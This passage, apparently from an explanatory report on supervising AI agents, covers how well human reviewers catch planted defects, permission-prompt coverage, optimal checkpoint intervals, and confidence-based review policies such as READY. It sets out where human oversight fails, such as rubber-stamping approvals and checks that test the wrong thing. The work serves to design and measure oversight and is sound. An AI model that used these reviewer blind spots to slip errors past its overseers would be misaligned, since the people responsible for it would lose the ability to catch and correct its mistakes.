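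Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent), although in 65 of the 71 they did at least one check beyond the supplied tests, such as running the code on an example or asking the agent to review it.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did an additional check | 65 |
| Checked for a problem related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
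| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect after recognizing it this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects through other inspection, bringing the total to 28. Many checks missed defects because they tested the wrong thing. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge might not expose the fault. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. All of these tests might count equally as evidence of review in an activity log.

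People were also poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. But a rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings.

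The agent's visible failures may have made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task where the supplied tests failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group included only six people, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

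Feedback may have a more lasting benefit. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Practice could also have contributed, since nobody completed a second round without feedback.

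The study used short tasks and defects the researchers had inserted, so 39 percent is not a catch rate for ordinary code review. The study does show that a test of attention must measure whether the reviewer found the problem, because counting checks would have recorded most of the failures as successes.

### Better indicators of attention

Planting faults is the most direct way to test whether a review process works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting artificial failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses into the stream of requests. For a case from past work, the organization first gives reviewers enough time and resources to establish the right answer. It then measures how often reviewers catch the same kind of problem under their normal workload.

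As in Anthropic's experiment, the planted request must not be able to do any damage. The organization should also record how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. Overall accuracy can't replace the catch rate, because if 1 percent of requests are harmful, someone who approves them all is right 99 percent of the time and catches nothing. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about automated verifiers and recommend measuring how often a verifier accepts actual errors.

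An organization would need to plant about 180 faults to measure a catch rate of around 13.6 percent to within 5 percentage points. At one planted fault per 100 requests, that would take 18,000 requests, which is practical for a large team but not for one developer. Planting faults more often would shorten the test, and Ghanem recommends regular exposure to planted faults to keep reviewers alert. But reviewers who expect to be tested may be more careful than those who do not, in which case the result would apply only while the testing continues.

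Review time is much easier to collect, and it becomes useful when compared with how long a competent person needs for the review. If reading a migration script takes 90 seconds and the median approval takes four seconds, most approvals did not involve reading the script. Ghanem would also compare review time with the time available for the decision. If an action cannot wait for competent review, having a person approve each instance is the wrong control, and the person should instead set limits in advance on what the software may do.

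In the Python study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code rather than looking for the defect. When people caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and heart rates, but neither reliably predicted who would find a defect, so timing was the more useful measure here, though a crude one.

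Another test compares a reviewer's refusals with the agent's known error rate. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing it. This is a reasonable test over many requests. If 1 percent of requests are bad, 20 requests have an 82 percent chance of containing none, so a reviewer who approves them all may have done nothing wrong. With 300 requests, that chance falls to 5 percent. But refusing about as often as the agent errs does not show that a reviewer is paying attention, because the random reviewer with a 97 percent approval rate would pass that test too.

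### Coverage multiplied by catch rate

A gate prevents harm only if the dangerous operation reaches a person and the person refuses it. Multiplying coverage by the catch rate combines these two conditions:

share stopped beforehand = coverage × catch rate

The example run's coverage is 2/12. If the user caught clearly dangerous commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, the result would be:

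2/12 × 13.6% = 2.3%

On these assumptions, the run's permission prompts would stop about one in 44 clearly dangerous consequential operations (2.3 percent) before they ran. The calculation also assumes that an operation with a gate is no more likely to be dangerous than one without. If the user had put gates on the two riskiest operations, the prompts would protect against more than 2.3 percent of the harm.

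The number of prompts affects the result because the catch rate may fall during a session. The table applies the experiment's early catch rate of 17 percent and late rate of 5 percent to two ways of achieving full coverage.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Assumed catch rate | Stopped beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 17% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Approval of only the 12 consequential operations | 100% | 17% | 17% |
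| Approval of all 400 tool calls | 100% | About 5% | About 5% |

The 5 percent figure is slightly too low for the last arrangement, because a few of the consequential operations might be among the first 50 prompts. Even so, two arrangements with the same coverage could differ about threefold in how much danger a person stops. The one with 400 prompts would have a much higher checkpoint density.

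## Working out how many checkpoints are needed

The figures so far don't show whether 23 checkpoints were too many or too few for the example run. That depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much harm a mistake does and how much effort a check takes. A density calculated from these quantities is called a required density, to distinguish it from the observed density that the earlier measures describe.

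### The best interval between checks

A simple model rests on three assumptions. Each check takes C minutes. Errors occur at random, averaging λ per minute of agent work. After an error, everything the agent does is useless until a check finds the error, and the agent then resumes from where it went wrong.

If a person checks every τ minutes, the checks cost C/τ minutes per minute of work. An error is equally likely at any point between two checks, so the agent wastes half an interval on average before the next one. With λ errors per minute, this waste comes to λτ/2. The total is:

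time lost per minute of agent work = C/τ + λτ/2

Short intervals increase the first term and long ones increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

−C/τ² + λ/2 = 0, so τ = √(2C/λ)

If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent makes one error per 600 minutes, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes. Checks and wasted work then take up a total of 7.7 minutes per hour of agent work, split equally. The exact interval matters little, since the total would be 8.0 minutes with a check every 60 minutes or every 100. Misjudging the error rate by a factor of four would raise the total to only 25 percent above the minimum.

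The time a check takes, C, is easier to get wrong. If the time spent reading the agent's work grows in proportion to the work, it adds the same amount per minute of work at any interval, so only the fixed part of a check, such as recalling the task and opening the files, affects the best interval. The formula also treats a minute of a person's time as equal to a minute of the agent's. If the person's time is worth ten times as much, C becomes 50 and the interval rises to about 245 minutes.

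### Checks that miss errors

Suppose each check finds an existing error with probability q. It then takes an average of 1/q checks to find one. The first comes half an interval after the error, and each further check adds a whole interval, so the average waste is τ/2 + (1/q − 1)τ, or τ(1/q − 1/2). Minimizing the new total gives:

time lost per minute of agent work = C/τ + λτ(1/q − 1/2)

τ = √(C/(λ(1/q − 1/2)))

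With perfect checks (q = 1), this is the original formula. At q = 0.5, the interval falls from 77 to 45 minutes and the loss rises to 13.4 minutes per hour. A less reliable reviewer therefore has to check more often, and the agent still wastes more work.

This version assumes that each check is an independent chance to find the error. But a reviewer who tests the wrong thing, as many people did in the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues, may miss the same error every time.

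### Older versions of the formula

*A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derives the same square-root formula for how often a computer should save the state of a job that might crash. For an IBM computer that failed every 14.72 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save, the best interval was 21 minutes.

Young assumed that operators would notice a crash at once, so the lost work was whatever the computer had done since the last save. An agent's error can go unnoticed until the next check, so the lost work is whatever the agent does between the error and that check. Both losses average half the interval between saves or checks, so the formulas match.

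The square-root formula is an approximation that works when errors are rare. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, compared it with simulations in which saving took 5 minutes and restarting took 10. The formula worked well when failures came every 24 hours on average, but failed entirely when they came every 15 minutes. It is therefore also a poor guide for supervising an agent that errs that often.

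Research on equipment inspection is a closer match, because some faults show up only when someone looks. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) calculate an "inspection density", the number of inspections per unit of time, for a system where a failure costs more the longer it goes undetected. When the failure rate is constant and inspections are instantaneous, their result for inspections that can miss a failure matches the formula with q.

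The required checkpoint density rises with the square root of both the failure rate and the cost per minute of an undetected failure. An agent that makes four times as many errors during one stage of a job needs checks twice as often in that stage. If errors cost nine times as much per minute once the agent reaches the live database, the interval between checks should fall from 77 to about 26 minutes. The user in the example run did the opposite, checking every 3 minutes at the start and then leaving the agent alone for 150 minutes.

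If an error forces the agent to redo the whole interval, including the part before the error, the average loss doubles to τ and the best interval becomes √(C/λ), or 55 minutes in the example. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for agents that roll back in this way. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the rule correctly predicted the best interval at every level of checking overhead tested. A program did the checking, so the result supports the arithmetic but does not show how well the rule works with human reviewers.

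*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, which tested 48 people. The researchers used a similar model to decide when an agent should ask for confirmation. With these checks, tasks took 13.54 percent less time on average than when people confirmed only at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred the intermediate checks.

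### Three checks instead of 23

For the example run, an interval of 77 minutes means about three checks in 240 minutes. The 23 actual checkpoints can be compared with three evenly spaced ones by calculating how much work each arrangement would waste. An error falls in a gap of g minutes with probability of about λg and wastes g/2 minutes on average, so:

expected waste = λ × sum of squared gaps ÷ 2

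The squared gaps in the run add up to 23,330, and dividing that by 1,200 gives about 19 minutes of wasted work. Checks at minutes 80, 160 and 240 would waste 16 minutes. These three checks would therefore waste less work than the user's 23, even if we generously assume that someone who approves a shell command also notices any earlier mistake.

### Where the model fails

The model is unsuitable for irreversible harm, such as deleting a table that has no backup, because it assumes that finding an error sooner always reduces the loss. Such an action needs a gate, and the number of gates depends on the number of dangerous operations rather than on time. A gate is worth its cost if:

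chance the action is wrong × chance the reviewer stops it × harm > cost of the check

If an action has a 1 percent chance of being a mistake, the reviewer stops half of all mistakes, and each check takes 5 minutes, the checkpoint is worthwhile when a mistake would do harm equivalent to more than 1,000 minutes of work.

The model also fails if reviewers get worse when they check more often. Suppose a reviewer who checks every 77 minutes finds half of existing errors (q = 0.5). The formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, which would cut the loss from 15.5 to 13.4 minutes per hour if the reviewer stayed as careful. But if the extra checks reduced q to 0.25, the loss would rise to 22.4 minutes per hour. Recalculating with the lower q would give an interval of 29 minutes, which might tire the reviewer further.

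A single interval may not suit every run. In *Cadence* (2026), one AI model inspected the work of another, an agent that had solved 145 of the 300 programming tasks without inspection. On the other 155, the agent solved 23.87 percent with an inspection every 3 steps and 14.19 percent with one every 15. On the tasks it had already solved, it succeeded at least 88.28 percent of the time at every interval. Frequent checks helped on the tasks the agent had failed alone and were not needed on the rest, but someone starting a new run does not know which kind it will be.

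A check is worth making only if someone can act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) proves that evaluation has no value if its results cannot affect repairs. It also finds the same square-root form for how often to re-evaluate an agent whose performance drifts.

### READY: choosing a review policy for a reliability target

Instead of minimizing wasted time, an organization can decide how reliable the work must be and calculate how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for this from the company Scale AI. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. It has four steps:

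1. Set a reliability target, such as the right result in 76 percent of cases, whether it comes from the agent or a reviewer.
2. Run the agent on sample cases without review, and record which results are right.
3. Using some of the cases, find the cheapest review policy that meets the target.
4. Freeze that policy and test it on the remaining cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

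The study applied this to audits of patient records. In one type of case, the agent had to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also stated its confidence in each answer. The policy accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person, so that:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer success

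cost per case = cost of running the agent + share reviewed × cost of a review

Reviewer success is the probability that a reviewed case ends with the right answer. If every review costs the same, the policy with the fewest reviews is the cheapest.

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases, using half to choose each threshold and half to test it. For a target of 76 percent, they required 81 percent on the first half, because a threshold that barely meets the target on the cases used to choose it will often fall short on new ones. Across a range of targets, 95 percent of policies qualified with this 5-point margin and only 46 percent without it.

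Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review. The figures for accuracy without review come from the first half of the cases, and the other figures come from the second half.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
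| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success at which this policy qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

In both cases the estimated reliability is well above 76 percent, so less review could reach 76 percent on average. The method required these larger shares to make a statistically supported claim.

### Why stated confidence matters

Reviewing an answer that was already right achieves nothing, so a policy needs fewer reviews if the agent's wrong answers are concentrated among its least confident ones. If people reviewed cases at random, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 would each need about half of their cases reviewed to reach 81 percent. Selecting cases by confidence reduced that share by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Sonnet 5.

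The difference comes from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When ranked by confidence, a randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet 5 had about a 68 percent chance of placing above a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 60 percent for GPT-5.4. Uninformative confidence would give 50 percent. The confidence percentages the models state do not have to be accurate, because the policy uses only their order.

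The confidence values do have to vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and it met the target only when everything was reviewed. Having few distinct values can also make it misleading to compare systems at a single target. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed 61.9 percent review and MiniMax 33.9 percent because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

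### If reviewers are right less often

Nobody reviewed any cases in the study, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would succeed 90 percent of the time, then repeated the analysis with other rates. At 80 percent, the share of cases needing review rises from 39.2 to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 29.6 to 41.6 percent for Sonnet 5. Nine of the 16 systems would need every case reviewed, up from one. Across all systems and 31 reliability targets, the average share reviewed rises from 53.0 to 76.3 percent.

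As in the interval model, weaker reviewers make more reviews necessary, because each review corrects fewer mistakes. The reviewers' success rate also limits how reliable the reviewed cases can be. If reviewers succeed 80 percent of the time, no amount of review can raise that reliability above 80 percent.

An assumed success rate of 90 percent is demanding. The published results imply that Sonnet 5 was right in about 55 percent of the cases it sent to review. To reach 90 percent, a clinician who started from its answers would have to correct nearly four in five of the wrong ones without making any right ones wrong. Correcting 39 percent of them, the rate at which people fixed hidden defects in the Python study, would give a success rate of about 73 percent, which is enough for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify but not for GPT-5.4's. A clinician who repeated the whole audit might do better, at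 a higher cost per review.

The audit is also easy to analyze because review comes after the agent has finished, so the researchers could test many thresholds on the same saved runs. In a database migration, a reviewer's refusal changes what the agent does next. READY allows for review policies that affect the run in this way, but evaluating one requires running or simulating the agent with the reviews in place, which the study did not do.

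### Counting visits to states that need a person

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimate the cost of review during a run. They describe a workflow as a set of states, such as "invoice received", and mark the states in which a person must make the next decision. Their formula is:

cost per case = a × T + (h − a) × V

Here a is the cost of an agent decision, h is the cost of a human decision, T is the expected number of decisions in a case, and V is the expected number of visits to states that require a person.

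For example, suppose an agent that processes invoices has two states, routine and exception, and only exceptions require a person. After a routine decision, there is a 60 percent chance of another routine decision, a 20 percent chance of an exception and a 20 percent chance that the case ends. After an exception, the case returns to the routine state. If every case starts there, the expected numbers of visits, R and X, satisfy:

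R = 1 + 0.6R + X and X = 0.2R, so R = 5 and X = 1

A case therefore has six decisions on average, five made by the agent and one by a person. At $0.10 per agent decision and $5 per human decision, it costs 0.10 × 5 + 5 × 1, or $5.50. Halving the chance of an exception, and raising the chance of a routine decision to match, would cut the cost to $3.00. Half of the states require a person in both versions, so counting states would not show the change.

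Pal and Bhattacharya require a human decision in workflow states that are rare in past records, involve a lot of money, or have an unpredictable next step. They tested this rule on a company's purchasing records, with a simulated agent that chose the most common next step from earlier cases. When they tolerated more unpredictability, people made fewer decisions, but a smaller share of cases was completed safely.

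| Unpredictability allowed | Human decisions per case | Cases completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

"Safely" means that every decision the agent made alone matched the historical record, although a different decision might also have been acceptable. The calculation treats every human decision as correct. If people were right 90 percent of the time and every case had the average number of human decisions, safe completion would be roughly 40 percent in the first row and 37 percent in the last, and most of the benefit of the additional human decisions would disappear.

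### Required and observed density

A required review share includes a standard for how much review is enough, which observed density lacks. Suppose a hospital reviews 35 percent of an agent's audits. Under READY's assumptions with a 76 percent target, that is more than enough for Sonnet 5 but too little for GPT-5.4. If reviewers succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 90, it is too little for both.

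The required share is only as reliable as the estimate of reviewer success, which should be measured on the kind of cases the policy sends to people. The agent was least confident in those cases, and people may find them harder too. A success rate measured while clinicians reviewed 30 percent of cases may also not hold when they review 69 percent.
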